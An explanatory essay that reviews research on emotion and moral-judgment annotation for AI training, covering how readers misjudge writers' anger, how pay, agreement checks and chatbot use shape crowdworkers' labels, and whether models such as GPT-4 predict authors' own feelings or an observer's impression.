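Readers often missed even strong anger. When writers gave anger the highest rating, readers marked none 59% of the time, compared with 18% for joy. In one post, a writer said that a car tyre was flat and that someone might have done it on purpose. The writer rated both sadness and anger at 3. All three readers saw the sadness, but two saw no anger and the third rated it 1. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022), a later study of the same dataset, uses the term "hidden-anger sentences"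 for posts in which the writer rated anger at least two points higher than the readers did.

The researchers' figures imply that when a reader marked anger, the writer had also marked at least some about three-quarters of the time. But readers marked it in only 22% of the cases where writers had reported it. An "anger" label from readers like these is therefore fairly trustworthy, while the absence of one is weak evidence that the writer felt no anger. A dataset with only the readers' labels would show anger in about 5% of the posts, although the writers reported it in 15%.

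Part of this difference may come from the instructions. Writers rated their own emotions, but readers rated the emotions they "received" from the post, which a reader could take to mean her own reaction. A reader who isn't angry about a stranger's tyre could honestly answer 0 while knowing that the writer was furious. But the wording probably doesn't explain all of the missing anger, because readers in Li and colleagues' study were clearly told to label the author's emotions and also missed more of the authors' labels than they added of their own.

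Observer labels can still help predict how writers feel. Kajiwara and colleagues trained one copy of BERT, an early language model, on writers' ratings of their own posts and another on readers' average ratings, then tested both on posts by ten new writers. The copy trained on readers' ratings better predicted what the new writers said they had felt, with an agreement of 0.24 compared with 0.14 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This is probably because each of the 30 writers in the training data used the scale differently, while the readers' ratings lean in one direction but are consistent, which makes them easier to learn from. The readers' average rating was much more accurate than either copy, with an agreement of 0.49.

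### Outrage that readers overrate

Brady and colleagues found the opposite error in tweets about American politics, where readers overestimated how outraged the tweeters were. They used machine learning to find tweets with high or low levels of outrage and contacted the people who posted them, according to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023). Within 15 minutes of posting, the tweeters reported how outraged and happy they were, so they had little time to forget or cool down. Other people then read the tweets and judged how outraged and happy the tweeters had been when they wrote them. The study had 333 tweeters and 650 observers in total, as PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023) reports.

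Observers thought the writers were more outraged than the writers said they had been, but did not overestimate their happiness. People who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more, perhaps because using feeds that promote the angriest posts had led them to expect it.

Two further experiments tested what happens when these errors accumulate. Participants saw feeds of tweets whose outrage earlier observers had overestimated either a lot or only a little. Those who saw the heavily overestimated tweets judged the whole network to be more outraged. They also thought hostile messages were more acceptable there, and that its groups disliked each other more and held more extreme views. A dataset of observer labels could mislead in the same way, because small overestimates on individual tweets would together exaggerate how angry a population is.

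Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalysed the data and found that a processing error had duplicated observations in the first three studies, the ones that compare authors with observers. Duplicates count the same answer more than once, which makes a result look more certain than it is. After correcting the error, Carriere still reproduced all the reported effects. A calculation mistake is therefore unlikely to explain them, but the reanalysis did not test whether they hold for new authors and new tweets.

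The comparison also depends on the authors' honesty. Someone who has just posted a furious tweet may not want to admit their fury to a researcher, and then the observers would be closer to the truth than the self-report. Authors may also exaggerate their outrage when they tweet, in which case observers read the tweet correctly but overestimate how outraged the author felt. Brady told PsyPost that exaggeration didn't seem to account for the whole effect, but that the study wasn't designed to separate authors' motives from observers' bias.

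### Why the errors differ

Readers overestimated anger in one study and missed most of it in the other. The studies differ in language, country and instructions, and moral outrage is not the same as anger in general, so comparing them can't establish why their results differ. But the kind of post probably matters a lot. People who tweet about an election are often trying to persuade or impress an audience and share a vocabulary of condemnation, while people who post about a flat tyre are mostly telling friends about their day. If readers judge anger mainly by the wording, they will see too much of it in political tweets and too little in a complaint that just sounds tired. Observers made the same kind of mistake in the customer-service chats when they took "thank you" as a sign of gratitude.

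The way researchers choose posts may also contribute to the overestimate. Suppose the outrage in a tweet is the author's feeling plus a random amount that strengthens or weakens the wording. A program that picks the most outraged tweets will then pick many whose wording is stronger than the feeling, and even an unbiased reader will overestimate those authors' outrage. The same process would make readers underestimate the outrage behind the calmest tweets, so it can't by itself explain an overestimate across both groups. But anyone who builds a dataset by searching for angry posts will select many that overstate their authors' anger.

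A developer therefore couldn't correct observer labels by reducing every anger rating by a fixed amount. That might help with arguments about politicians, but it would further understate the anger people feel about damaged cars and broken heating. A model trained on the uncorrected labels could learn that a politician's insult makes people angrier than a landlord who leaves them without heating all winter, even if the people affected would say the opposite.

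## What does paid annotation do to the reactions it collects?

Suppose Marta labels text for a company to earn extra money, and one passage is about a landlord who changes the locks on a sick tenant. She has to rate how wrong this was from 1 to 5, giving her own reaction rather than guessing a stranger's feelings. But she knows that the company will compare her answer with other people's before it pays her. She can give the answer that fits her anger, or the one she expects the company to approve of.

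### Moral judgment with an audience

Psychologists have studied this choice mostly with sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. People who refuse to cause the harm tend to come across as warmer but less competent than people who accept it. Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, investigated whether people know this and adjust their answers accordingly. In one of their seven studies, 200 Americans imagined an interview for a scholarship they badly wanted. Half read that the foundation wanted someone good-natured and helpful, and half that it wanted someone skilled and ambitious. They all considered the same dilemma and gave three answers on a scale from 1 (harm is not appropriate) to 7 (harm is appropriate).

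| Average answer | Foundation wants warmth | Foundation wants competence |
|---|---|---|
| What they thought the interviewers expected | 4.60 | 5.64 |
| What they would judge privately | 5.28 | 5.16 |
| What they would say in the interview | 4.37 | 5.40 |

The public answers followed what people thought the interviewers wanted, while the private ones barely differed. Most of the distortion was toward accepting less harm. When the foundation wanted warmth, people accepted harm 0.91 points less in public than in private, but when it wanted competence, they accepted it only 0.24 points more. Rom explains in *Impression Formation and Impression Management* that the idea came from her own experience. She had faced a moral dilemma while applying for a fellowship and had tried to guess which answer the interviewers expected.

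The interview in the study was imaginary, and people who answer a private and a public question side by side may feel that the two answers should differ. Another of Rom and Conway's studies is closer to annotation. They told 120 German students that the study measured either logical reasoning or emotional competency, then asked for judgments on three dilemmas. Acceptance of harm averaged 4.74 out of 7 in the logic group and 4.06 in the emotion group. The students had no scholarship to win, yet a one-line description of the study's purpose changed their answers. They may have wanted to look good at whatever the study measured, or the description may have put them in a more logical or emotional frame of mind. Telling annotators at the start of their guidelines that the project will make AI kinder could have either effect.

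A real audience can also change people's answers. Andersson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial and moral behavior under decision reveal in a public environment*, had 374 Swedish students sit in small groups and answer with silent clickers. For about half of them, a screen then showed each person's answer beside their name and photo, and the experimenter read it aloud. On average, these students chose to sacrifice someone in about 0.3 fewer of four moral dilemmas. They were also more likely to cooperate in a game with the others in the room (84% compared with 72%), but they gave no more to charity. Since the audience changed only some answers, no standard correction for it would work.

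Lee et al. (2018) likewise found that people were less willing to sacrifice someone when observers were present. *You can't judge me!* (2024) used a virtual observer instead and found no such effect, though its 62 participants were too few to rule out a small one. Annotators are somewhere between observed and private, because nobody watches them work but somebody with power over their pay will read what they write. The private group in Sweden had more privacy, because even the experimenters could not connect answers with names.

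### Evidence from labelling tasks

Few studies have directly tested social desirability in annotation. A good test would tell a random half of the annotators that their labels were anonymous and the other half that the client would see their names, then compare the labels. For now, the case for a large effect rests on survey research and laboratory studies like the ones above.

There is better evidence that instructions change labels. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites an experiment in which researchers showed annotators Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, and the annotators' own opinions moved part of the way towards it. The annotators may have found the definition persuasive or taken it as a hint about the right answer. Either way, anyone using their labels to learn what ordinary people think of hateful tweets would partly be measuring Twitter's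 policy.

Even the layout of the screen affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 annotators labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, each using one of five randomly assigned layouts. Annotators labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. The one-screen layout also produced the fewest "offensive" labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

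Survey researchers call part of this *satisficing*, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of thinking through all the options. It is separate from wanting approval. A worker paid a fixed amount per item has an obvious reason to satisfice, because the second thoughts that might turn a mild first impression into anger take time she isn't paid for. Kern and colleagues paid by the hour, so piecework probably doesn't explain the differences they found.

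### What agreement checks reward

Companies can't check an annotator's answer against her feelings, so they usually check it against other annotators' answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had done annotation work, nine of whom had also managed it. Most of the managers tried to reach high agreement, partly because they felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it, although several acknowledged that people can agree and be wrong. The paper also describes earlier research in which managers treated every low-agreement answer as a mistake and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. When many people disagree, unclear instructions or too little information in the text are more likely explanations than annotator mistakes.

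*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers and concluded that fear of non-payment leads workers, especially in poorer countries, to suppress their own views and guess what the client wants.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Marta earns 10 cents for an item only if her answer matches that of another worker, picked at random. She is outraged by the eviction but expects only 40% of the other workers to be. She can expect to earn 4 cents if she marks "outrageous" and 6 cents if she marks "not outrageous". In practice, a company is more likely to drop workers whose overall agreement is low than to pay for each match, but that also gives workers a reason to choose the answer they expect from others.

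Now suppose that everyone reasons like this. Take a dataset in which 60% of people are outraged by half of the events and 40% by the other half. If workers answer honestly, two of them agree on any event with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Agreement by chance would be 0.50, so Krippendorff's alpha is

(0.52 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.04.

A manager would throw this dataset away. If the workers feel the same but instead all give the answer they expect from the majority, and they guess the majority correctly, alpha is 1. The dataset then looks flawless, but it no longer shows that 40% of people were outraged by events it labels "not outrageous". Alpha is also 1 if the workers all make the same wrong guesses about the majority.

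*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells an example of researchers pursuing agreement too hard. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using rules designed to make coders agree. The coders did agree, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

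Developers often remove the remaining disagreement by keeping only the majority's label. This also affects some groups more than others, because people with relevant experience are often in the minority. Munir and colleagues cite research in which changing the raters on a panel changed 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

Still, a company that paid for every answer without checking any would get many careless answers. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees mentioned tired annotators, and annotators who judged a text's sentiment from its keywords without reading it properly. But an agreement check can't distinguish a careless annotator from an attentive one who feels differently from most people, so it penalises both.

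### Emotions written to order

In *sanitized crowdwork*, an annotator like Marta has little to react to, because instructions, filters and invented scenarios remove most occasions for real emotion before she starts. Some of this is deliberate and decent. The word filter for *GoEmotions*, for example, spared the raters some unpleasant reading. But removing this material makes the remaining reactions milder than those the original would have caused.

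EmpatheticDialogues, introduced by Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, is a well-known example of emotional text written for pay. It contains about 25,000 short conversations by 810 crowdworkers. For each conversation, one worker chose an emotion word, such as "proud" or "afraid", from a few options and described a situation when they had felt that way. They then discussed it with another worker, who played the listener.

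In ordinary life a feeling follows an event, but here the worker started with the word for a feeling and looked for an event to match it. The event was supposed to be real, but it was over, and the worker had to describe it to a stranger who was being paid to be sympathetic. A worker who had chosen "angry" would probably pick a story in which the anger was easy to explain and reflected well on them. Marta might well tell the eviction story, but she is unlikely to mention the neighbour she hasn't visited. The dataset is a good source for how people think a kind conversation should go, which is what its creators wanted for training more empathetic chatbots, but it is a weaker source for what it's like to be angry.

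Many moral datasets use invented events. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has over 130,000 examples. Crowdworkers wrote many of the scenarios, and the researchers kept cases on which people largely agreed and left out ambiguous dilemmas.

Sap, Horvitz and colleagues (2020) measured how invented stories differ from true ones in *Recollection versus Imagination*. They asked crowdworkers to write about a memorable event from the past six months and to summarise it in a few sentences. Other workers received only the summary and wrote a story as if the event had happened to them. A few months later, the researchers asked some of the original writers to retell their stories. The collection has 6,854 stories.

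The researchers used a language model to compare how predictable each sentence was from the ones before it with how predictable it was from the topic alone. Imagined stories flowed more smoothly from one sentence to the next and relied more on general knowledge of how such things usually go, while remembered stories described more specific events. Remembered stories that people had often thought about or retold also flowed more smoothly, so experiences gradually become tidier in memory.

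If moral scenarios are like these imagined stories, they will contain typical wrongs, victims and reactions. Someone who invents an eviction will probably include a cruel landlord and a frightened tenant, but is less likely to think of a bystander whose anger is mixed with worry about her own lease. A model trained on such scenarios can learn how people judge familiar kinds of conduct, but it will have fewer examples of what people notice when something has happened to them. This is an extrapolation, because Sap and colleagues compared the flow and content of stories, not the strength of their emotions or the accuracy of moral judgments about them.

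*Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues, 2009) offers more direct evidence that people misjudge how they would react to a moral wrong. Some participants witnessed a racist comment, and others imagined witnessing it. Those who imagined it predicted that they would be very upset. Those who witnessed it reported relatively little distress and were more willing than people had predicted to work with the person who made the comment. Scenario-based datasets collect answers like those of the participants who imagined the scene. For racism, such answers exaggerated the feeling in the direction most people would approve of.

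### Labelling disturbing material

Developers need people to read abusive text in order to build a filter for it, so some annotators spend all day reading material that others never see. In January 2023, *TIME* reported on workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. Four of the workers told *TIME* that the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read about.

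Experiments mostly suggest that repeated exposure makes people's ratings milder, although these accounts might suggest that it keeps reactions sharp or even sharpens them. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, people rated the misconduct they had already read about as less unethical than new misconduct, and more repetition generally made them more lenient.

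An annotator usually sees thousands of different offensive texts rather than the same one repeatedly. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) studied something closer to this. In two Polish surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, those who encountered hate speech more often were less sensitive to it. In a small experiment with 76 people, exposure to hate speech also lowered sensitivity, which suggests that exposure at least partly explains the survey results.

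Annotation work can distress a worker and also dull their reactions to milder material. A worker who can't forget a few terrible passages may, because of them, mark an ordinary insult as harmless. Evidence that the work hurts people therefore doesn't show that their labels stay accurate, and consistent labels don't show that a worker is coping.

Kern and colleagues' experiment hints at how quickly annotators' judgments may become milder. In two of its five layouts, annotators answered one question about each of up to 50 tweets, then went through the same tweets again with the other question. Annotators who looked for offensive language on the first pass found it in 59.0% of tweets, compared with 54.4% for those who looked for it on the second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators do worse work on the second pass. Familiarity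 could also explain the drop, because the annotators had already read every tweet.

Annotators can also change by getting better. The 25 annotators in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) labelled 1,021 dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence. They became more confident as they worked, the quality of their labels changed, and these changes affected the performance of language models trained on the labels. The effect was stronger among experts. The material wasn't disturbing, but the study shows that one annotator's earlier and later labels in a dataset can reflect somewhat different judgment.

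Few researchers check for drift. The simplest way is to give annotators some of the same items again later, but Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 language processing papers that found only 56 that reported doing so. One of their interviewees thought the check especially important for subjective tasks, because people's understanding of what they are labelling changes as they work. Showing each annotator the items in a different random order would make comparisons between items fairer, since no item would always come late in the day. However, the average label would still be too mild if everyone had grown used to the material.

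### When a chatbot gives the answer

A worker under time pressure can also have a chatbot answer for her. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 crowdworkers to shorten summaries of medical research. Using keystrokes and a detector trained for the task, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the texts. In a follow-up with workers from another platform, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the rate at about 30%. Asking workers not to use chatbots and adding obstacles such as disabling copy and paste together roughly halved that rate.

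Those figures are from 2023 and concern a dull writing task that chatbots do well, so they are a poor guide to how many workers now use chatbots to label emotions. In late 2025, though, two of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they had struggled to stop crowdworkers from using language models. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in labelling than in writing, because a requester can look for a chatbot's style in a paragraph but not in a tick beside "anger".

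Harvey and colleagues treat a worker's use of a chatbot as a different kind of fault from a wrong label. If a task asks what people prefer or how a text makes them feel, a chatbot's answer is invalid even when it matches the one the worker would have given. Other projects supply the machine's answer themselves. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from producing labels to checking a machine's, and report that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the thinking needed to reject it. If Marta's screen already shows "4, quite wrong", she needs a stronger reason to enter a 5 than if the box were empty.

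Then it matters how the machine's answers differ from people's. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) audited three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters) on tweets that people had already labelled. In one set of 500 tweets, people had labelled 43% as hate speech. Mistral labelled 75% as hate speech and Qwen 71%, mostly because they flagged more than half of the tweets that people had considered harmless.

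Zephyr labelled 43% of the tweets hateful, the same share as the human annotators, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed about 68 of the 215 tweets that people had labelled hateful and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285. Its leniency showed more clearly on another set, where it missed 73% of the tweets that people had labelled offensive and wrongly flagged only 3% of the rest.

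On abortion, all three models labeled too few tweets as opposed and too many as neutral. Human annotators labeled 67.5% of 280 tweets as opposed to abortion, compared with 27.9% for Zephyr and 43.9% each for Mistral and Qwen. Different prompts didn't reliably help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's figure to 53.9%, but adding language about safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1%.

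Kotte interprets these errors as social desirability. On this view, one model avoids harsh labels, another uses them freely to avoid seeming permissive, and all of them soften strong political positions. The pattern on abortion fits this interpretation well. The hate-speech results support it less, because a tendency that can explain both too many and too few harsh labels is hard to test, and small models also often misread text. Kotte acknowledges that the models differ in too many ways to show which part of their training is responsible. All three are also far less capable than the best current models.

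The audit compared the model's output with human labels, not with anyone's feelings. If the people who labelled the abortion tweets misread some of the writers, or gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, a model that matched them perfectly would have made the same errors and received a perfect score.

Models also lean towards socially approved answers when they play survey respondents. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave three models the profiles of 5,441 imaginary Americans and compared their answers with a real election survey. On sensitive subjects, the models chose approved answers more often than the real respondents did. The researchers suspect this is largely a side effect of training models not to express harmful stereotypes. So a worker who hands the task to a chatbot may well submit the same label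 as one who wants to hide a disreputable reaction.

### What ratings of AI answers record

The ratings that turn a text predictor into an assistant are a form of paid annotation too, and they are even further from a record of feeling. In the usual task, a rater sees two or more answers to one prompt and decides which is better. Many developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

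1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Suppose that Marta rates replies to someone who has just been evicted. If one reply has a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the model predicts that she will choose the first 73% of the time. If the scores are −2 and −3, because both replies are so tactless that they make her wince, the prediction is again 73%. Only the difference matters, so these comparisons can't reveal whether a rater was choosing between two good answers or two awful ones. Kraus and Kroll make a related point when they note that this kind of training reduces preference to a single dimension. A reply may win because it was accurate, because it was warm or because the other one was too long.

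Raters' feelings do affect their choices, since a reply that irritates Marta will probably lose, but the data don't contain the irritation as such.

Agreement checks shape these ratings as well. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their judgments matched those of its researchers. The test was a reasonable way to find careful people who understood the task, but it also made people who reacted very differently from the researchers less likely to be hired. Eckman (2025), a survey methodologist, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2023 that the bias he was most nervous about was that of "the human feedback raters".

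### Borrowing from survey research

Survey researchers have spent decades studying people's tendency to give the answer that sounds best. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should use this research, because few developers are trained in collecting data. Eckman's later practical advice includes decent pay, short instructions at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, trial runs of the task, many and varied labellers, and full documentation. These steps should reduce carelessness and confusion, but they would do less about workers who understand the question and prefer not to answer it truthfully.

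Anonymity is a better remedy for that, and so is neutral or indirect wording. Chapala and colleagues cite research in which people gave fewer socially approved answers when the question was about somebody else, and they found that third-person wording alone also helped with two of their three models. Asking Marta how angry "most people" would be about the eviction may get a more candid answer, but it would be unclear whether she was describing her own anger or guessing about strangers.

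Another option is to ask annotators separately how wrong the act was and how angry they felt, much as Rom and Conway asked separately for private and public answers. An annotator who wasn't angry could then say so without seeming to excuse the landlord. Developers would also need to stop making pay depend on agreement, at least for the question about anger, where disagreement isn't a sign of poor work.

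Giving annotators the same items again would help explain why they disagree. An annotator who keeps giving the same unusual answer probably means it, while one whose answers change may not be paying attention. But repeating items can't show whether someone who always gives the approved answer means it, because their answers would be consistent either way.

Developers could also publish each annotator's labels, as *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) recommends, so that a majority vote doesn't permanently erase minority labels. They could give more weight to labels from groups that are underrepresented among annotators, as pollsters routinely do. If tenants make up 40% of the public but only 20% of the annotators, each tenant's label would count double. Weighting corrects the balance between groups, but it can't recover a reaction that both tenants and landlords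 have learned not to report.

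## Do models predict what people feel or what observers think they feel?

Training on this material could teach a model to estimate what a writer felt, or what a typical reader would think the writer felt. The two estimates are often the same, as when someone writes that her dog has died. To find out which one a model has learned, researchers need texts about which the writer and several readers have answered the same questions, and the writer's answers must differ from the readers' fairly often.

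### GPT-4 and the average reader

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) reports the first direct test. The texts came from crowd-enVENT, a collection in which people described an emotional event in their own lives and rated it from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and whether it clashed with their standards. For 1,200 of these events, five readers each guessed the author's ratings. Tak and Gratch had GPT-4 rate the same events and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement.

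On 20 of the 21 appraisals, GPT-4's ratings agreed more with the readers' average than with the author's own ratings. For pleasantness, GPT-4's agreement was 0.91 with the readers and 0.80 with the authors, and agreement between readers and authors was 0.81. The exception was whether the author could easily live with the consequences, which neither GPT-4 nor the readers could predict. GPT-4's choice of emotion word was also closer to the readers' most common choice than to the author's. Tak and Gratch concluded that GPT-4 had essentially learned a general observer's viewpoint.

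An experiment with 200 invented stories supported the same conclusion. Psychologists had written each story to evoke one of 20 emotions, and GPT-4's average ratings of the stories correlated with people's at 0.84 or more on eight of ten appraisals. Tak and Gratch then trained a program to identify the intended emotion from the ratings alone. It was right 94.5% of the time with GPT-4's ratings and 45.8% with people's. This is partly because GPT-4 was in effect one rater answering eight times, while the human ratings came from many people who differed. Still, GPT-4 evidently does very well on events with a standard emotional meaning.

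### How much of the difference is noise?

One weakness of the main comparison is that an average of five ratings contains less random error than one person's rating, so any ratings that reflect the event at all will tend to agree more with the average. GPT-4 also agreed with the authors about as well as the average reader did. Its mean agreement with them across the 21 appraisals was 0.46, compared with 0.50 for the average reader, and it did better than the average reader on six appraisals.

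The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much noise matters. Suppose that a reader's rating has a variance of 1. A share r of this is a view that all readers have in common, and the rest is random error, so two readers' ratings correlate at r. Averaging five readers divides the error by five, which leaves a variance of

r + (1 − r)/5 = (1 + 4r)/5.

GPT-4 can match only the view that readers share, so its covariance with one reader is the same as with the average of five. Its correlation with one reader should then be √((1 + 4r)/5) times its correlation with the average, where r is the correlation between two readers. For pleasantness, r was 0.743 and GPT-4's correlation with the average was 0.91, which gives 0.89 × 0.91 = 0.81. If authors were no different from readers, GPT-4's correlation with them should have been about 0.81, and it was 0.80.

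| Appraisal | GPT-4 and average reader | GPT-4 and author | Expected with author from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event was pleasant | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| It clashed with my standards | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| I tried to shut it out of my mind | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| It took a lot of energy | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| It needed an immediate response | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

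Noise alone could therefore account for about nine-tenths of the average difference. The calculation treats alpha as a correlation, which is close enough for a rough check. More importantly, it assumes that an author's rating contains as much random error as a single reader's.

That assumption may be wrong, since authors know far more about their own lives than readers do. Suppose authors rated their events a second time and their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.8. After correcting for noise, GPT-4's ratings would correlate with the authors' settled views at about 0.52 (0.46/√0.8) and with the readers' common view at about 0.70, a large difference in perspective. If authors agreed with themselves at only 0.43, as readers do with one another, the first figure would be 0.71 and there would be no difference. The comparison had only one set of ratings from each author, so it can't show which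 case is closer to the truth.

Missing information could also make GPT-4's answers look like an observer's. About 800 of the 1,200 descriptions were no longer than 100 characters, and the researchers had masked words naming the emotion in the versions readers saw. If Marta's entry were "I read that a landlord locked out a sick tenant", a reader and a model would both have to rely on what usually upsets people, because the entry doesn't mention that her own lease ends in the spring. Their answers would agree and miss her fear, even if the model's training had favoured authors' feelings over observers' opinions.

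To separate these explanations, a study would ask authors to rate their events again some weeks later and would compare the model with one randomly chosen reader at a time. The most informative events would be those where the author gave the same unusual answer twice while the readers agreed on a different one. Researchers could also ask the model how the author rated the event, and then how a stranger would think the author rated it. If the model can tell feelings from impressions, its second answer should move toward the readers' ratings. Finally, researchers could add facts about the author to the prompt. If the model predicted fear after being told about Marta's lease, its earlier mistake would have come from the short text and not from an observer's viewpoint.

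### Newer tests

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is only of historical interest unless later models behave the same way. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) also used GPT-4 and the same 1,200 events, but made a fairer comparison, between one run of the model and single readers. GPT-4 predicted the authors' ratings of their own experiences slightly better than an individual reader did. Its root mean square error, a measure that counts large mistakes more heavily, was 1.45 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.57 for the readers, and GPT-4 was closer on all 21 appraisals.

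The paper also reports that taking the most common of five answers cut the readers' error to 0.99 and GPT-4's from 1.61 to 1.12. The readers' result fits the noise objection, but GPT-4's error fell by a suspiciously large amount. Its runs differed from one another by only about 0.61 points, and if those differences were random, removing all of them would lower its error only to about 1.55. Whatever produced the GPT-4 figure may have affected the readers' figure too, so the single-answer comparison is safer.

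Both GPT-4 and the readers did better on longer descriptions, but the improvement levelled off at around 400 to 500 characters. Their error curves had a similar shape, as one would expect if missing facts caused many of the mistakes on both sides.

Bagdon and colleagues tested a more recent but small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on social media posts with images. It identified the main emotions that authors said they had expressed about as well as a majority vote of three readers did, with an F1 score of 0.49 compared with the readers' 0.48. The researchers also trained an older model, CLIP, on thousands of posts that other people had written and labelled. It scored only 0.51 overall but did much better than the readers on surprise (0.50 compared with 0.34) and fear (0.56 compared with 0.45). CLIP may have learned some signs from the writers' labels that readers overlook. But the researchers had collected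 equal numbers of posts for each emotion, so CLIP could also have learned those proportions in training, whereas readers had no reason to expect that a sixth of the posts would be about surprise.

Results for speech are similar. El-Tawil and colleagues tested models on unscripted monologues and found that they predicted the speakers' own ratings about as well as human observers did, though both barely predicted activation. Further training on the actors' ratings of themselves raised the best activation score only to 0.13. It also made one audio model's valence predictions much worse, possibly because what a model learns from acted speech transfers poorly to unscripted speech.

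Models newer than GPT-4 still have this problem. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, found that models still struggle to match the emotions people disclose about themselves, and that some models use emotion terms consistent with established theories but miss clues in the context. *CAREBench* (2026) includes much stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and instructs them to take the perspective of a story's narrator, which is half of the two-question test suggested above. In a pilot study, letting models reason at length before answering did not significantly improve their results, which suggests that more reasoning alone won't recover what a narrator left out.

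These scores measure how close models come to authors, so they can't show whether models' answers have moved away from readers'. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison between models, authors and readers on the strongest current models with equal noise on both sides. The available evidence supports only the conclusion that models can recover authors' answers about as well as a human reader, and sometimes better, as Li and colleagues' study of labelled posts also found. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses crowd-enVENT to study how models represent emotion internally, but it analyses only the events where the model chose the author's label, which leaves out those where the two differed.

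TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) describes a widely reported June 2026 study of a different question. Researchers used prompts to induce seven states, including anxiety, anger and sadness, in six models, among them GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models' answers on psychological rating scales changed accordingly, and a breathing exercise in the prompt reduced the effect. After a sadness prompt, models also tended to complete sentences more negatively, as people with depression do.

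This shows that models can continue a sad text in a sad way, but it doesn't compare their answers with what particular people felt or what observers thought those people felt. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out that the scales are for people reporting their own feelings, while a model may just be playing a role well. Aceituno Cea adds that the researchers measured the negative bias in only one model, and that sadness, anger and disgust scores stayed above their starting levels after the exercise.

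### Angry men and sad women

Stereotypes offer another way to test whether models learn from impressions of emotion. If people in two groups report the same emotion after the same kind of event, but a model predicts different emotions for them, the model must have learned something about the groups that the reports don't support.

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave five models (GPT-4, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Llama 2) 7,586 short descriptions of events from an international survey. For each event, they told the model to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion it would feel. The models answered "anger" 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women. They answered "sadness" 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. The largest Llama model chose anger five times as often for men as for women. Mistral showed the smallest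 differences, followed by GPT-4.

One of the events was "When I had a serious argument with a dear person." The woman who reported it had felt angry. The smallest Llama model predicted anger for a man and sadness for a woman.

To compare predictions with self-reports more generally, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues limited one model, Llama2-13b, to the seven emotions in the survey. For men's anger, its recall was 0.93 and its precision was 0.51. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the model's predictions of an emotion to people's reports of it, so the model chose anger for men 1.8 times as often as men reported it. For women's anger, the ratio was 0.49/0.81 = 0.6. The model chose sadness for women 2.1 times as often as women reported it, but for men only slightly more often than men reported it.

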